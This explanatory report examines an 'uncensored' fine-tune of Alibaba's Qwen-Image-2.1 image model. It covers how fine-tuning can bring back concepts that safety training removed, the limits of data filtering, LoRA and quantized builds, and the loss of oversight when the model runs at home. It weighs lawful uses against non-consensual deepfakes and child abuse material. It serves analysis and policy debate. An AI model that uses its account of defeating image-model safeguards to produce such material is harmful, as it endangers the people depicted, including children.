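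He and colleagues conclude that such changes generally fail to persist. The count of unsafe pictures rose every time, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter hid seven pictures from the raters after the safety change, and none after procedures A and B. If all seven were unsafe, the total after the safety change was 9, and it fell to 5 with A and 8 with B. Only C clearly increased it, to 15. The filter makes mistakes, so the true total after the safety change was probably between 2, the number the raters counted, and 9. The FLUX results avoid this problem because the filter blocked nothing, but a rise from 3 to 7 in 50 pictures could be due to chance.

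Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Unstable Unlearning*, that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on seemingly unrelated pictures could bring back removed concepts, even though nobody in the experiments was trying to defeat the safeguard. Restoring a concept is presumably easier for a publisher who intends to do it.

Filtering the training data might be harder to undo, because a model that never learned something has no suppressed ability that someone could restore. The best evidence comes from text models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the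 missing material, whereas earlier safeguards often failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge.

Results for images are much less encouraging. For legal and ethical reasons, Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. They tried more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in training pictures, and none found every child. Filtering gave limited protection when users could only send prompts to a model, and none when they had its weights. Further training could bring the concept back even after perfect filtering.

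The difference may be partly due to what the models had to learn. Specialist biology consists of many separate facts, and a model that lacks them can't easily work them out from the rest of its training. A filtered image model has still learned about faces, skin, light and posture, so a missing subject may be mostly a new arrangement of familiar parts. Neither study tested this explanation. The image results are more relevant to the Chatr Labs release, and they suggest that Alibaba could not have prevented the release by filtering alone.

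### What Alibaba filtered, and what Chatr Labs could have changed

Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of data selection for the company's first Qwen-Image model. The first stage included an NSFW filter to exclude "sexual, violent, or other offensive material". The report doesn't give the filter's accuracy, its cut-off, or the number of images it removed.

The filter evidently left many pictures of people in the training data. Alibaba collected billions of captioned pictures, and about 13% of them, at least a couple of hundred million, were in a category for portraits, sports and other human activities. The model therefore had ample material on clothed people and much less on unclothed bodies.

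The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes six stages of filtering for the next model, again with an NSFW filter in the first. Alibaba added editing examples in the second stage, and the report doesn't mention an NSFW filter for those. The company may have screened them separately, but if it didn't, the model could be less restricted when it edits pictures than when it makes them from text.

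No account of how Alibaba filtered the training data for Qwen-Image-2.1 has surfaced. Alibaba probably filtered it much as before, since the new model closely follows Qwen-Image-2.0 in other respects, but this is a guess. If so, Chatr Labs most likely taught the model the subjects missing from the filtered data. That would require pictures of those subjects, which fits the company's claim to have trained on a million images.

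The weights may have contained little else to undo. Alibaba refined Qwen-Image-2.0 after its main training using five reward models, which are networks that score pictures so that training can favour the better ones. They scored beauty, match with the prompt, portraits, how well edits followed instructions, and consistency between the original and the edit, but not safety. Alibaba may have run a safety stage that the report doesn't mention, but the portrait reward would push the model toward more realistic skin and anatomy.

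The text encoder, Qwen3-VL, is a less likely place for a deliberate restriction. As a chatbot it might decline some requests, but in the image model it never writes a reply, so it can't refuse in words. Its safety training might still slightly affect the numbers it passes on. An encoder can also limit a model without anyone intending it to, as Rutkowski's disappearance from Stable Diffusion shows.

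Qwen-Image-2.0 also has a separate prompt enhancer, a 9-billion-parameter language model that expands short requests into detailed ones. A company could use such a component to tone down or reject requests. Alibaba trained this one to keep the user's intent and produce attractive pictures, and the report doesn't mention a safety role. Someone who runs only the text encoder, diffusion transformer and VAE doesn't use the enhancer.

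Alibaba also doesn't seem to have supplied a filter for finished pictures. The copy of its 2025 model described earlier has no folder for one. If Qwen-Image-2.1 is the same, anyone who downloads Alibaba's original already has a model without this filter. Someone who had only used the original through a website might credit Chatr Labs with removing a restriction that the website had imposed.

"Uncensored" therefore probably means that Chatr Labs taught the model to draw subjects that Alibaba had left out. Alibaba's first filter covered violence and other offensive material as well as sex, so the word could refer to gore, nudity or both. A model trained on a million pictures of one might be no better than Alibaba's at the other.

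## What training on a million images can change

How much a million training images can change Alibaba's model depends at least as much on the images themselves and the training method as on how many images there are.

### The training objective

For each picture, the training software prepares a noisy mixture:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · e

Here x_0 is the picture after the VAE has compressed it, e is a grid of random noise of the same size, and t is the noise level, which the software picks at random between 0 and 1. The diffusion transformer receives the mixture, the noise level and c, the text encoder's numbers for the caption. Its output is a prediction, v(x_t, t, c). Training tries to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong that prediction is:

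L = ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (e − x_0)‖²

The software computes it by subtracting the target e − x_0 from the prediction, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. The target is the rate at which the mixture changes as t rises. Generation runs the other way, from noise to picture, so each denoising step subtracts the network's output.

Suppose one number in the compressed picture is 0.8, the noise at that point is −0.4, and t is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.5 and the target is −1.2. A prediction of −1.0 adds 0.04 to the loss. A perfect prediction would recover the original number, since 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

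Each update to the weights uses the average loss over a batch of pictures. Editing examples use the same loss, but x_0 is the edited picture, and the network also receives the original.

Chatr Labs has not said which training objective it used, but this one is standard. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* uses it with the time scale reversed, and Lee reports the same kind of loss for Krea 2.

Training with the ordinary loss may cause trouble if Chatr Labs started from the Turbo version. Many different pictures could produce the same noisy mixture, and the prediction with the lowest expected loss is an average over all of them. A model that takes 40 small steps can correct its direction along the way, but eight large steps in an average direction tend to produce blur. Alibaba trained the fast version of Qwen-Image-2.0 with a different objective, to match the range of pictures that the slower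 version produces. If Alibaba made Turbo in a similar way, further training with the ordinary loss could weaken Turbo's ability to make sharp pictures in eight steps.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a transformer's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, LoRA computes

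W_new = W + A · B

where A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and r, the rank, is a small number that the developer chooses. Multiplying A by B gives a table the same size as W, but training only has to set the numbers in A and B.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it has two parts of 4,096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 in total, which is 128 times fewer. But the adapter can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that the method rests on the hypothesis that the changes needed in fine-tuning are simple enough to be made in a small number of directions.

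The main practical difference is memory. *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that full fine-tuning must store extra numbers for every weight, including the latest correction and running records of earlier ones. A common arrangement takes 16 bytes per weight, or about 112 gigabytes for a network of 7 billion weights, while an RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes. With LoRA, the frozen weights take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and only the adapter needs the extra storage. Chatr Labs could have rented larger machines, so this doesn't show which method it used.

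The finished files might show whether the publisher trained an adapter or fine-tuned the whole model. A publisher can add an adapter's update, A · B, to the original weights and release what looks like a fully retrained model. But anyone could subtract Alibaba's matrices from the new ones and compute the rank of the difference. A rank-16 adapter would leave a difference of rank 16 or less, apart from small rounding errors, whereas full fine-tuning would normally leave one of much higher rank.

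### One million in proportion

At 256 images per update, an assumed but reasonable figure, one pass through a million images takes about 3,906 updates.

A million images is tiny next to the number used to train a base model. Alibaba collected billions of captioned pictures for its first Qwen-Image. Krea's Lee described collections of two to ten billion images in a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). A million is 0.05% of two billion and 0.01% of ten billion.

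The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* gives the number of updates and the batch sizes for each stage of training, which allows a closer comparison. The totals below are ranges because batch size varied with image resolution. They count an image every time the network processes it.

| Training run | Updates | Examples per update | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0, pre-training | 700,000 | 16,000 to 32,000 | 11 to 22 billion |
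| Qwen-Image-2.0, continued pre-training | 250,000 | 4,000 to 16,000 | 1 to 4 billion |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, supervised fine-tuning | About 10,000 | 4,000 to 16,000 | 40 to 160 million |
| One million images, one pass | 3,906 | 256 | 1 million |
| One million images, ten passes | 39,063 | 256 | 10 million |

Even Alibaba's short fine-tuning stage, meant to make pictures more attractive, processed at least 40 times as many examples as one pass through a million images.

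A million images can change the model more than these shares suggest, because the model trains on them last. They may be the only images in the fine-tuning run, in which case every update pushes the model toward them. A million is also a lot for fine-tuning. Krea used a small, hand-picked set for that stage, and Lee reports that once there were enough images, quality mattered far more than scale. A publisher who chose images carefully might have got better results with fewer.

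### What such a run can shift

Style is probably the easiest thing to change. The companion-app company Character.ai describes its own versions of Qwen-Image in *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026). It trained them to draw in many art styles, put several characters in one scene, and follow camera directions covering 245 positions (five distances, seven horizontal angles and seven vertical angles). Comics pages needed a separate model. The company chose the side-by-side pictures it shows and doesn't say how many training images it used, so the post shows that a business can adapt Qwen-Image in these ways but not how much data it takes.

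*Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for Qwen-Image-2.1 itself. The researchers gave the model a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, along with a fixed instruction to complete the task. The original model scored 0% on all six kinds of task. They then trained a rank-16 adapter for each kind, using 2,500 updates. At 256 images per update, one pass through a million images would take about 3,900.

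After training, the model copied a new string of characters into the box 91.5% of the time. It applied a familiar rule, such as writing a word backwards, to new words in 11.7% of cases and scored 0.5% on arithmetic. It scored 0% on factual questions, even those it had been trained on about 19 times each. More data and higher ranks did not change the pattern.

The text encoder had most of the answers to the factual questions, but the diffusion transformer wrote none of them. When Chu and colleagues decoded the encoder's numbers, the start of the correct answer was among the ten likeliest continuations for 140 of the 150 questions.

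A short training run can bring out an ability close to what the model already does, such as drawing letters that are visible in its input, without improving its reasoning. Nudity is probably closer to drawing letters than to reasoning, since the model already draws skin, faces and posture. Scenes with several bodies in contact are likely to be harder, because even the best image models do badly on anatomy.

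Whether the model follows requests for the new subjects depends largely on the captions. When Qwen-Image-2.0 failed because it had too few training examples of something, Alibaba collected more and had people review them. When the model could already draw the thing but misinterpreted the request, Alibaba improved the software that rewrites prompts. Some of what users call censorship may be this second kind of failure, which doesn't require new pictures to fix.

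### What it can damage

The loss measures only how well the network handles the current training pictures, so training can weaken abilities that those pictures don't exercise. Researchers call this forgetting.

*Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (2024) compared original image models with customised ones on 10,000 prompts written by real users. It found that customisation also changed images unrelated to its intended subject. Some differed in appearance, and in others the model drew one kind of object in place of another. The second kind of change is more worrying, because a difference in appearance doesn't necessarily make an image worse.

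Fine-tuning can also make a model follow prompts less closely. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) examined versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that researchers had trained to produce safer pictures. In several categories, pictures from one existing method matched their prompts significantly less well than pictures from the study's own method, which changes only the problem areas of a picture. Chatr Labs presumably trained in the opposite direction, but over-training on one goal could have the same side effect. The effect may be larger or smaller in Qwen-Image-2.1, which is a much newer and larger model than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

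The evidence on variety is more reassuring, though it comes from a toy problem. *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) started with a model that produced points in a single cluster and fine-tuned it to produce two. Training on examples recovered both clusters, while training the model to raise a score produced tightly bunched results. Chatr Labs says it trained on images, which suggests the first approach. If so, the variety of the output should roughly match the variety of the collection. A million pictures from a few studios could still lead the model to draw the same faces and rooms repeatedly. Repeated rounds of training on separate subjects add to the risk, according to *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025), because the model may forget older subjects or draw them with less variety.

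The model's ability to draw text seems especially vulnerable. Posters, slides, artworks and similar designs made up about 27% of the data for Alibaba's first Qwen-Image, and the company added artificial pictures of text because many Chinese characters are rare in photographs. If the Chatr Labs collection contains few words, training on it would do little to preserve the model's spelling. Having both models draw the same posters would test this inference. Editing could also get worse if the collection has no editing examples. Alibaba kept these at 30% of the data even during its final fine-tuning.

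Fine-tuning could also lower picture quality. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba used reward models to improve the predecessor's picture quality and how well it followed instructions. If Qwen-Image-2.1 was trained similarly, fine-tuning it on a million mediocre photographs would make its output look more like them.

A publisher can limit these changes. Alibaba made much smaller adjustments per update in the final stage of training than in pre-training, partly to preserve what the model had learned. LoRA may also help. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that it causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but some of that evidence comes from language models. Mixing ordinary pictures into the training data is another common precaution. If Chatr Labs did that, the number of images that make the model "uncensored" could be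 far below a million.

### What the figure leaves open

A million "images" could mean a million captioned pictures, a million before-and-after pairs (two million pictures), or half a million pairs. The count could also include cropped copies of the same photographs.

The source of the training images matters for both quality and consent. A publisher short of images might generate more with another model, but Lee found that even a small proportion of AI-generated images biased Krea's model, and the company excluded them from pre-training. If the images are photographs, the people in them may have agreed to publication, perhaps under a contract with a studio, but not to the use of their pictures to train a model that can produce new sexual images. People in photographs copied from the web may not have agreed even to publication.

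Even if everyone pictured in the million images had consented, the model could still draw people who had not. Alibaba sought out celebrity pictures to improve portraits in its first Qwen-Image. If Qwen-Image-2.1 learned famous faces in the same way, a version fine-tuned on nudity could generate nude images of celebrities even if its training data contained none.

Captioning a million pictures by hand would be slow, so Chatr Labs probably used a vision-language model, as Alibaba did. Alibaba had to discard captions that contained an apology instead of a description. Refusals and vague descriptions are presumably more common with explicit images, and training on them would make the fine-tuned model worse at drawing what a prompt describes.

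The most serious unknown is whether anyone screened the collection for child abuse material. Such screening can't be assumed. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B, a dataset Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion, and outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because Thiel relied largely on matching digital fingerprints of the pictures against lists of known abuse images, which misses new material, and many of the original links had gone dead.

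LAION, the German non-profit behind the collection, withdrew it that month. It published a cleaned version in August 2024 after removing 2,236 links with help from child-protection organisations. Around the same time, Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION pictures, off Hugging Face. Runway described this as the planned retirement of an old research model. Copies of the original dataset and the model remained in circulation.

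The suspected entries amounted to fewer than one in a million, but the rate is likely to be much higher in a collection chosen for its sexual content. Looking at a million pictures for five seconds each would take one person about 1,390 hours, or 35 working weeks. Chatr Labs therefore needed a team, an older collection that someone had already checked, or automated screening. Fingerprint matching catches only known images, and all the detectors that Creţu and colleagues tested missed some children. A credible account of the screening would have to include the methods used and what happened to the pictures they flagged.

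## The nine builds and the computers they run on

Chatr Labs says its model comes in nine optimized builds. Their formats, their sizes and the computers they suit are all unknown.

The builds are versions of one model, like a photograph saved as a large file for printing and several smaller ones for the web. ByteShape's *Qwen-Image-2512 GGUF (ShapeLearn Quantized)* offers one of Alibaba's 2025 models in six sizes, from 16.87 gigabytes down to 7.77. All six come from the same trained weights, so they differ in size and accuracy but not in training. Likewise, having nine builds doesn't mean the model was trained nine times. As a hypothetical example, a publisher could reach nine with one file in each of four number formats and five sizes in another.

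### How quantization works

The example code on Qwen's model card for the Turbo version loads the weights in BF16, a format that stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. One bit records the sign, eight set the number's rough size, and seven store its digits, giving between two and three significant figures.

Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A simple method divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds the result to a whole number:

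q = round(w / s)

The file stores q and s. To use the weight, the software multiplies them. The product s · q is close to w but rarely equal to it.

For example, the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.07 can be quantized to whole numbers from −7 to 7, which fit in four bits. The weight with the largest magnitude, −0.50, should map to −7, so the scale is s = 0.50 / 7, or about 0.0714.

| Original weight | w / s | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
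|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 4.62 | 5 | 0.357 | +0.027 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.071 | +0.001 |

Rounding can shift a weight by at most half the scale s, or about 0.036 here. Eight bits allow whole numbers from −127 to 127, so s falls to about 0.0039 and the largest possible error to about 0.002.

One unusually large weight can make the rounding less accurate for the others. If the four-bit example also contained a weight of 3.5, s would rise to 0.5. The weights 0.12 and 0.07 would both become zero, and 0.33 would become 0.5. Quantization software therefore divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. Storing the scales takes extra space. Thirty-two weights at four bits each, plus a 16-bit scale, take 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, so a "four-bit" file usually uses somewhat more than four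 bits per weight.

Some layers also tolerate rounding better than others. Unsloth measures how sensitive each part of the network is and keeps the important layers at higher precision. ByteShape chooses a format for each matrix separately, and its six builds average from 3.04 to 6.61 bits per weight.

Rounding also causes a problem for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. In the four-bit example, training that raised a weight from 0.33 to 0.34 would not change the stored number, since both values round to 5. A drop from 0.12 to 0.10 would change the stored number from 2 to 1, exaggerating the change. Over billions of weights these errors should largely cancel out, so a four-bit build of the Chatr Labs model would probably still draw the new subjects, though less reliably. But the errors would obscure the small differences that could show which Alibaba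 model the release is based on and whether Chatr Labs trained an adapter. Anyone making those comparisons would want a BF16 build, if one of the nine is in that format.

### The usual formats

Publishers have released Alibaba's model in most of the common formats. Unsloth offers the original in FP8, INT8 and GGUF. abenzerps tags its Turbo builds with FP8, NVFP4, GGUF and MLX. MLX is Apple's software for running models on its own chips.

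| Format | How it stores the weights | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16-bit floating-point numbers | Full accuracy and further training |
| FP8 | 8-bit floating-point numbers, usually with shared scales | Recent graphics cards that can calculate in FP8 |
| INT8 | 8-bit whole numbers with shared scales | A wider range of cards |
| NVFP4 | 4-bit floating-point numbers with a scale for every 16 weights | Nvidia's newest cards |
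| GGUF | A file format that can hold weights at many precisions | Home computers, including some without a large graphics card |

FP8 and INT8 both use eight bits per weight but space their values differently. If the largest weight in a group is 0.50, INT8 values are about 0.004 apart throughout, while FP8 values are about 0.036 apart near 0.50 and much closer together near zero. FP8 is therefore more precise only for weights within about 0.036 of zero. If the weights follow a bell curve and the largest is four standard deviations from zero, a little over three quarters of them fall outside that range, and INT8 stores those at least as precisely.

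A smaller file isn't necessarily faster. When a graphics card can't calculate in the format of the file, the software has to convert the weights back to 16 bits before using them. To gain speed, it can also round the activations, which are the numbers passing through the network, so that the card multiplies low-precision numbers directly:

Σ w · a ≈ s_w · s_a · Σ q_w · q_a

Here, a is an activation, q_w and q_a are the rounded weight and activation, and s_w and s_a are their scales. Unsloth's *Qwen Image 2512 FP8* describes FP8 and INT8 builds of an older Alibaba model that work this way. The FP8 file replaced an earlier one that Unsloth made without scales. Both were labeled "FP8", so the format in a build's name is a poor guide to its accuracy.

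### File sizes and the text encoder

A file's approximate size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. The text encoder makes up more than half of the total, but it is easy to forget because publishers often supply it as a separate download.

| Part | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer, 7 billion weights | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.9 GB |
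| Text encoder, 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Both | 30 GB | 15 GB | 8.4 GB |

A four-bit diffusion transformer and a 16-bit encoder still need about 20 gigabytes together. The VAE adds comparatively little.

The computer also needs memory for the calculations. mlx-community's *Qwen-Image-Flash-8bit (MLX)* gives figures for a faster version of Alibaba's larger 2025 model. The whole package shrinks from 57.7 gigabytes in BF16 to 28 at eight bits, and peak memory use falls from 57.4 gigabytes to 30.0.

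Unsloth gives the following starting points for Qwen-Image-2.1 and describes them as estimates, not tested minimums. Video memory is the graphics card's own memory, and Q4_K_M is a GGUF format that uses a little over four bits per weight.

| Available memory | Suggested build | Picture size |
|---|---|---|
| 12–16 GB of video memory | GGUF, Q4_K_M | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| 24 GB of video memory | INT8 or FP8 | 512 × 512 |
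| 24 GB of video memory | GGUF, Q4_K_M | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| 12–16 GB of ordinary memory, no graphics card | GGUF, Q4_K_M, with a four-bit text encoder | Not specified |
| 12–16 GB or more on an Apple computer | GGUF | Not specified |

The encoder would explain the small picture size for INT8 and FP8 on a 24-gigabyte card. At 16 bits, the encoder takes 16 gigabytes. Together with the 7-gigabyte file, that leaves less than one gigabyte for everything else.

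Software can get around this limit by offloading, which means keeping parts of the model in ordinary memory and moving them to the graphics card when needed. The encoder finishes before the diffusion transformer starts, so the two don't have to be on the card at the same time. Unsloth estimates that its FP8 build can run in 6 gigabytes of video memory with offloading. The computer then needs more ordinary memory, and each picture may take longer.

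The program used to run a build can also limit what it does. Unsloth's desktop program initially supported Qwen-Image-2.1 only for making pictures from text, although the model can also edit pictures. If the Chatr Labs builds have the same structure, a user could download an "Omni" model and be unable to edit pictures with it until the program added editing.

### How much accuracy the smaller builds lose

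Unsloth compared its two eight-bit builds of Alibaba's original model:

| Measure | INT8 build | FP8 build |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 7.26 GB | 7.12 GB |
| Mean LPIPS | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| Highest LPIPS | 0.167 | 0.329 |
| Mean SSIM | 0.936 | 0.899 |

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, estimates how different two pictures would look to a person. It runs both through a network trained to recognise images and compares the network's responses:

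d(x, y) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖a_l ⊙ (F_l(x)_p − F_l(y)_p)‖²

Here x and y are the pictures, F_l(x)_p is the list of responses at position p in layer l, scaled to a standard length, and N_l is the number of positions in that layer. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and a_l contains importance values fitted to people's judgments of which pictures look alike. Identical pictures score 0. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and scores identical pictures 1.

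For the older Qwen-Image-2512, Unsloth compared each quantized build with the BF16 model using the same random seed, so both started with the same noise. It presumably did the same here. INT8 came closer to the reference on all three measures, and its mean LPIPS was 43% lower. INT8's values are more evenly spaced, which probably explains part of the gap.

The older model showed an even larger gap, with a mean LPIPS of 0.036 for INT8 and 0.137 for FP8, but that comparison was unfair to FP8. The INT8 file was 27.3 gigabytes and the FP8 file 20.5, which suggests that Unsloth kept around a third of the INT8 build's weights at 16 bits. The two builds of Qwen-Image-2.1 are almost the same size, so comparing them is fairer.

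These scores measure how much a build's pictures differ from the full model's, not how good they are. A small rounding error in an early denoising step can change all the later steps. If the red bicycle ends up facing left instead of right, LPIPS will be high even though the picture is just as good. A user would care more about melted spokes or misspelled signs, which an average over whole pictures can hide.

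The figures also don't apply directly to Chatr Labs' builds, which may use different methods. Even with the same methods, fine-tuning could have made some layers more sensitive to rounding. A fair test would compare each build with Chatr Labs' own BF16 model, particularly on anatomy and lettering, where Alibaba's models already have trouble.

### Fewer steps instead of smaller numbers

Quantization mainly saves memory, while step distillation saves time by reducing the number of denoising steps. Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo uses step distillation to cut the steps from 40 to 8, which leaves the file size unchanged.

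Running the original model with only eight steps would work badly because the path from noise to picture curves. Each step follows a straight line in the direction the network gives, and longer lines stray further from the curve. For example, a value that starts at 1 and falls at a rate equal to its current size should reach 0.368 after one unit of time. Forty equal steps give 0.363 and eight give 0.344, an error about five times as large.

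Step distillation trains a "student" network to correct for this. The student learns to do in one step what the original model, the "teacher", does in several, as gen-ai.news explains. The student usually starts as a copy of the teacher, so it doesn't have to learn to generate images from scratch.

Nvidia used a related method for a four-step version of Alibaba's 2025 model, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Nvidia Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026). In this method, called distribution matching distillation, the student makes a picture in a few steps without having to follow the teacher's path. One network then estimates how to change the picture to make it more typical of the teacher's output, and another estimates how to make it more typical of the student's. Training pushes the student toward the first change and away from the second, until its pictures as a group resemble the teacher's.

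Distillation doesn't always take much data. *Qwen-Image Full Distillation Accelerated Model* describes a version of the 2025 model trained on 16,000 pictures, all of them made by the original. It cut the number of network passes from 80 to 15. The original needed 80 for its 40 steps because it used classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice per step, with and without the user's words, and exaggerates the difference:

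v = v_without + g · (v_with − v_without)

When g is 1, v_without cancels out, so each step needs only one pass. Unsloth's main recommendation is to run Qwen-Image-2.1 this way, so its 40 steps should take 40 passes and Turbo's 8 steps should take 8.

Turbo needs a fifth as many passes as the original, but the whole process is less than five times faster because the text encoder and the VAE still have to run. Suppose each pass takes 0.6 seconds and the text encoder and VAE together take 4 seconds. The original then needs 28 seconds per picture and Turbo needs 8.8, which is a little over three times faster.

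It is unknown whether any Chatr Labs build uses step distillation. If one does, the company could have fine-tuned Turbo, with the risk of blur described earlier, or fine-tuned the original model and then distilled the result. In the second case, a model distilled using only pictures of landscapes and ordinary portraits might lose some of the subjects that Chatr Labs had added. A distilled build would be a partial exception to the rule that builds share the same trained weights, because distillation is further training.

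A publisher can combine the two methods, as abenzerps did by quantizing Turbo, so the nine builds could include a file that is both small and fast.

### Oversight when the model runs at home

Alibaba offers Turbo both as a download and through a hosted service. A hosted service can filter single requests and also look for patterns across them. For example, Alibaba could notice one account uploading photographs of many people and asking for the same change to each. No provider can notice this when a downloaded build runs on the user's own computer.

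Local use can still leave records. Unsloth's program saves each finished picture with its prompt and settings in a gallery on the user's computer. Police who seized the computer might find these files useful, but the owner can delete them, and a provider never sees them.

Small builds let more people work this way. Unsloth estimates that a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory is enough, as is an Apple computer with a similar amount, and that a patient user may not need a graphics card at all. Distillation does more to increase the number of pictures a person can make. At the speeds assumed above, a computer running for eight hours would make about 1,000 pictures with the original model and 3,300 with Turbo.

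Some people who avoid Alibaba's service will rent a computer in a data centre rather than use their own. The data centre's operator knows who is paying but may not inspect the pictures. Others will use a website that runs the altered model for them. The website's owner could apply filters and keep logs, but a site that advertises "uncensored" pictures has little reason to filter much. Small, fast builds lower the costs of these services too.

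The effect of the nine builds is easy to overstate, though, because home users could already run Alibaba's model. gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models* (2026) described it in September as able to run on consumer-grade graphics cards, and Martindale named the RTX 3090. Those reports may refer to quantized versions, but the full-size model should fit too. Its diffusion transformer takes up 14 of the card's 24 gigabytes once the software has moved the encoder out of the card's memory. A fine-tuned model of the same size would need no more memory.

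Chatr Labs' decision to publish small builds may not matter much either, because anyone with the BF16 weights can quantize them with free software. Outsiders did this quickly for Alibaba's original. Unsloth's guide to its own builds includes a screenshot whose file name is dated September 22, two days after gen-ai.news reported the release. If a website removed the small Chatr Labs builds but left a full-size one online, replacements could appear within days.

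## Uses and harms of unrestricted image models

Unrestricted image models can make lawful pictures that other models refuse or draw badly. They can also make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Chatr Labs is not known to have stated its model's purpose, so this section's arguments for and against unrestricted models come from people writing about other models.

### The case for unrestricted models

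Eric Hartford, a developer who released several early uncensored chatbots, made the general case for unrestricted models in a 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*. He argued that people from different cultures want different rules, that refusals obstruct legitimate work such as writing a novel with cruel characters, and that a computer's owner should decide what it does. Developers could still add their own restrictions to an unrestricted model. The post was about text, but the same arguments apply to images.

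Lawful adult art is the most obvious use. Many countries allow adults to make nude or sexual pictures of invented adults, and there is clearly demand for them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined 15,349 altered versions of two families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. On Hugging Face, versions with openly sexual names made up 4% of the total but 10% of monthly downloads. Versions for depicting a particular real person received only about 1% of downloads, so most users of the sexual models probably wanted invented people. The names don't show what users made with them, though, and a general sexual model can also produce pictures of someone real.

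The need for medical and historical images is a weaker argument for this release. A filter meant for gore or nudity could block a nurse preparing a lesson on burns or a museum illustrating a famine. But medical pictures have to be accurate, and all current image models are weak at anatomy. Training on a million extra pictures would help only if they showed the right things, and pictures chosen for their sexual content would do little to improve a model's images of burns. Realistic historical scenes also carry a risk, because people may later mistake them for real photographs.

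Filters sometimes block harmless requests. Boykis asked for dolphins and got a black square, and in the *DiffusionDB* check, fewer than a third of the pictures a detector flagged were sexual or otherwise unsafe. This is a good argument against crude filters, but most of them run outside the model. Alibaba's download doesn't seem to include one, so a user doesn't need the uncensored version to generate pictures of dolphins.

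Someone may reasonably want to retouch a nude photograph of themselves, or a picture of a surgical scar, without uploading it to a company. They can do this by running a model at home, including Alibaba's original. The altered version therefore offers more privacy only for pictures that the original can't make well.

Researchers also need models that produce unwanted material, for instance to train detectors or test safeguards. To measure how safeguards weaken, He and colleagues needed models that still drew unsafe pictures. Other researchers have avoided this need. Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues studied the descriptions of deepfake models without generating any pictures. For many experiments, a model with a documented training history would also be more useful than one trained on a million undocumented images.

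Hawkins and colleagues list architecture, animation, education and advertising among the uses of image generators, and say that open models give users more control. Few of those uses require nudity or gore, so most of the claimed benefits of open models don't depend on removing restrictions. The best reason to remove them is to generate lawful subjects that the base model draws badly, mainly naked adults and perhaps violence.

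### The case against them

The main objection is that a model able to draw realistic people and sexual scenes can also make sexual images of a specific person without their consent. The people depicted can suffer humiliation, harassment or blackmail even when everyone knows the images are fake. If the model runs on the user's own computer, no company can refuse the request.

Hawkins and colleagues note that people used Photoshop for this kind of abuse before AI. Photoshop takes skill and time for each picture, which limited how many people did this and how often. Image models remove much of that limit. The paper cites surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake.

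The objection to sexual images of children doesn't depend on consent. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and assesses child sexual abuse material, argues for restrictions on the tools themselves. Hannah Swirsky, its head of policy, said technology companies must "build tools which cannot be abused this way" (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) reports a poll about "uncensored" AI systems, in which 82% of British adults believed the government must ensure that such systems are safe by design.

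The poll is evidence of public concern, but it can't show whether a safe design is possible. No general image model with open weights is likely to fully meet Swirsky's standard, because users can train missing subjects back in. Taken literally, the standard would rule out Alibaba's original model as well as the Chatr Labs version. A narrower position would accept general models but object to publishers who make abuse easier, for example by adding sexual material without precautions.

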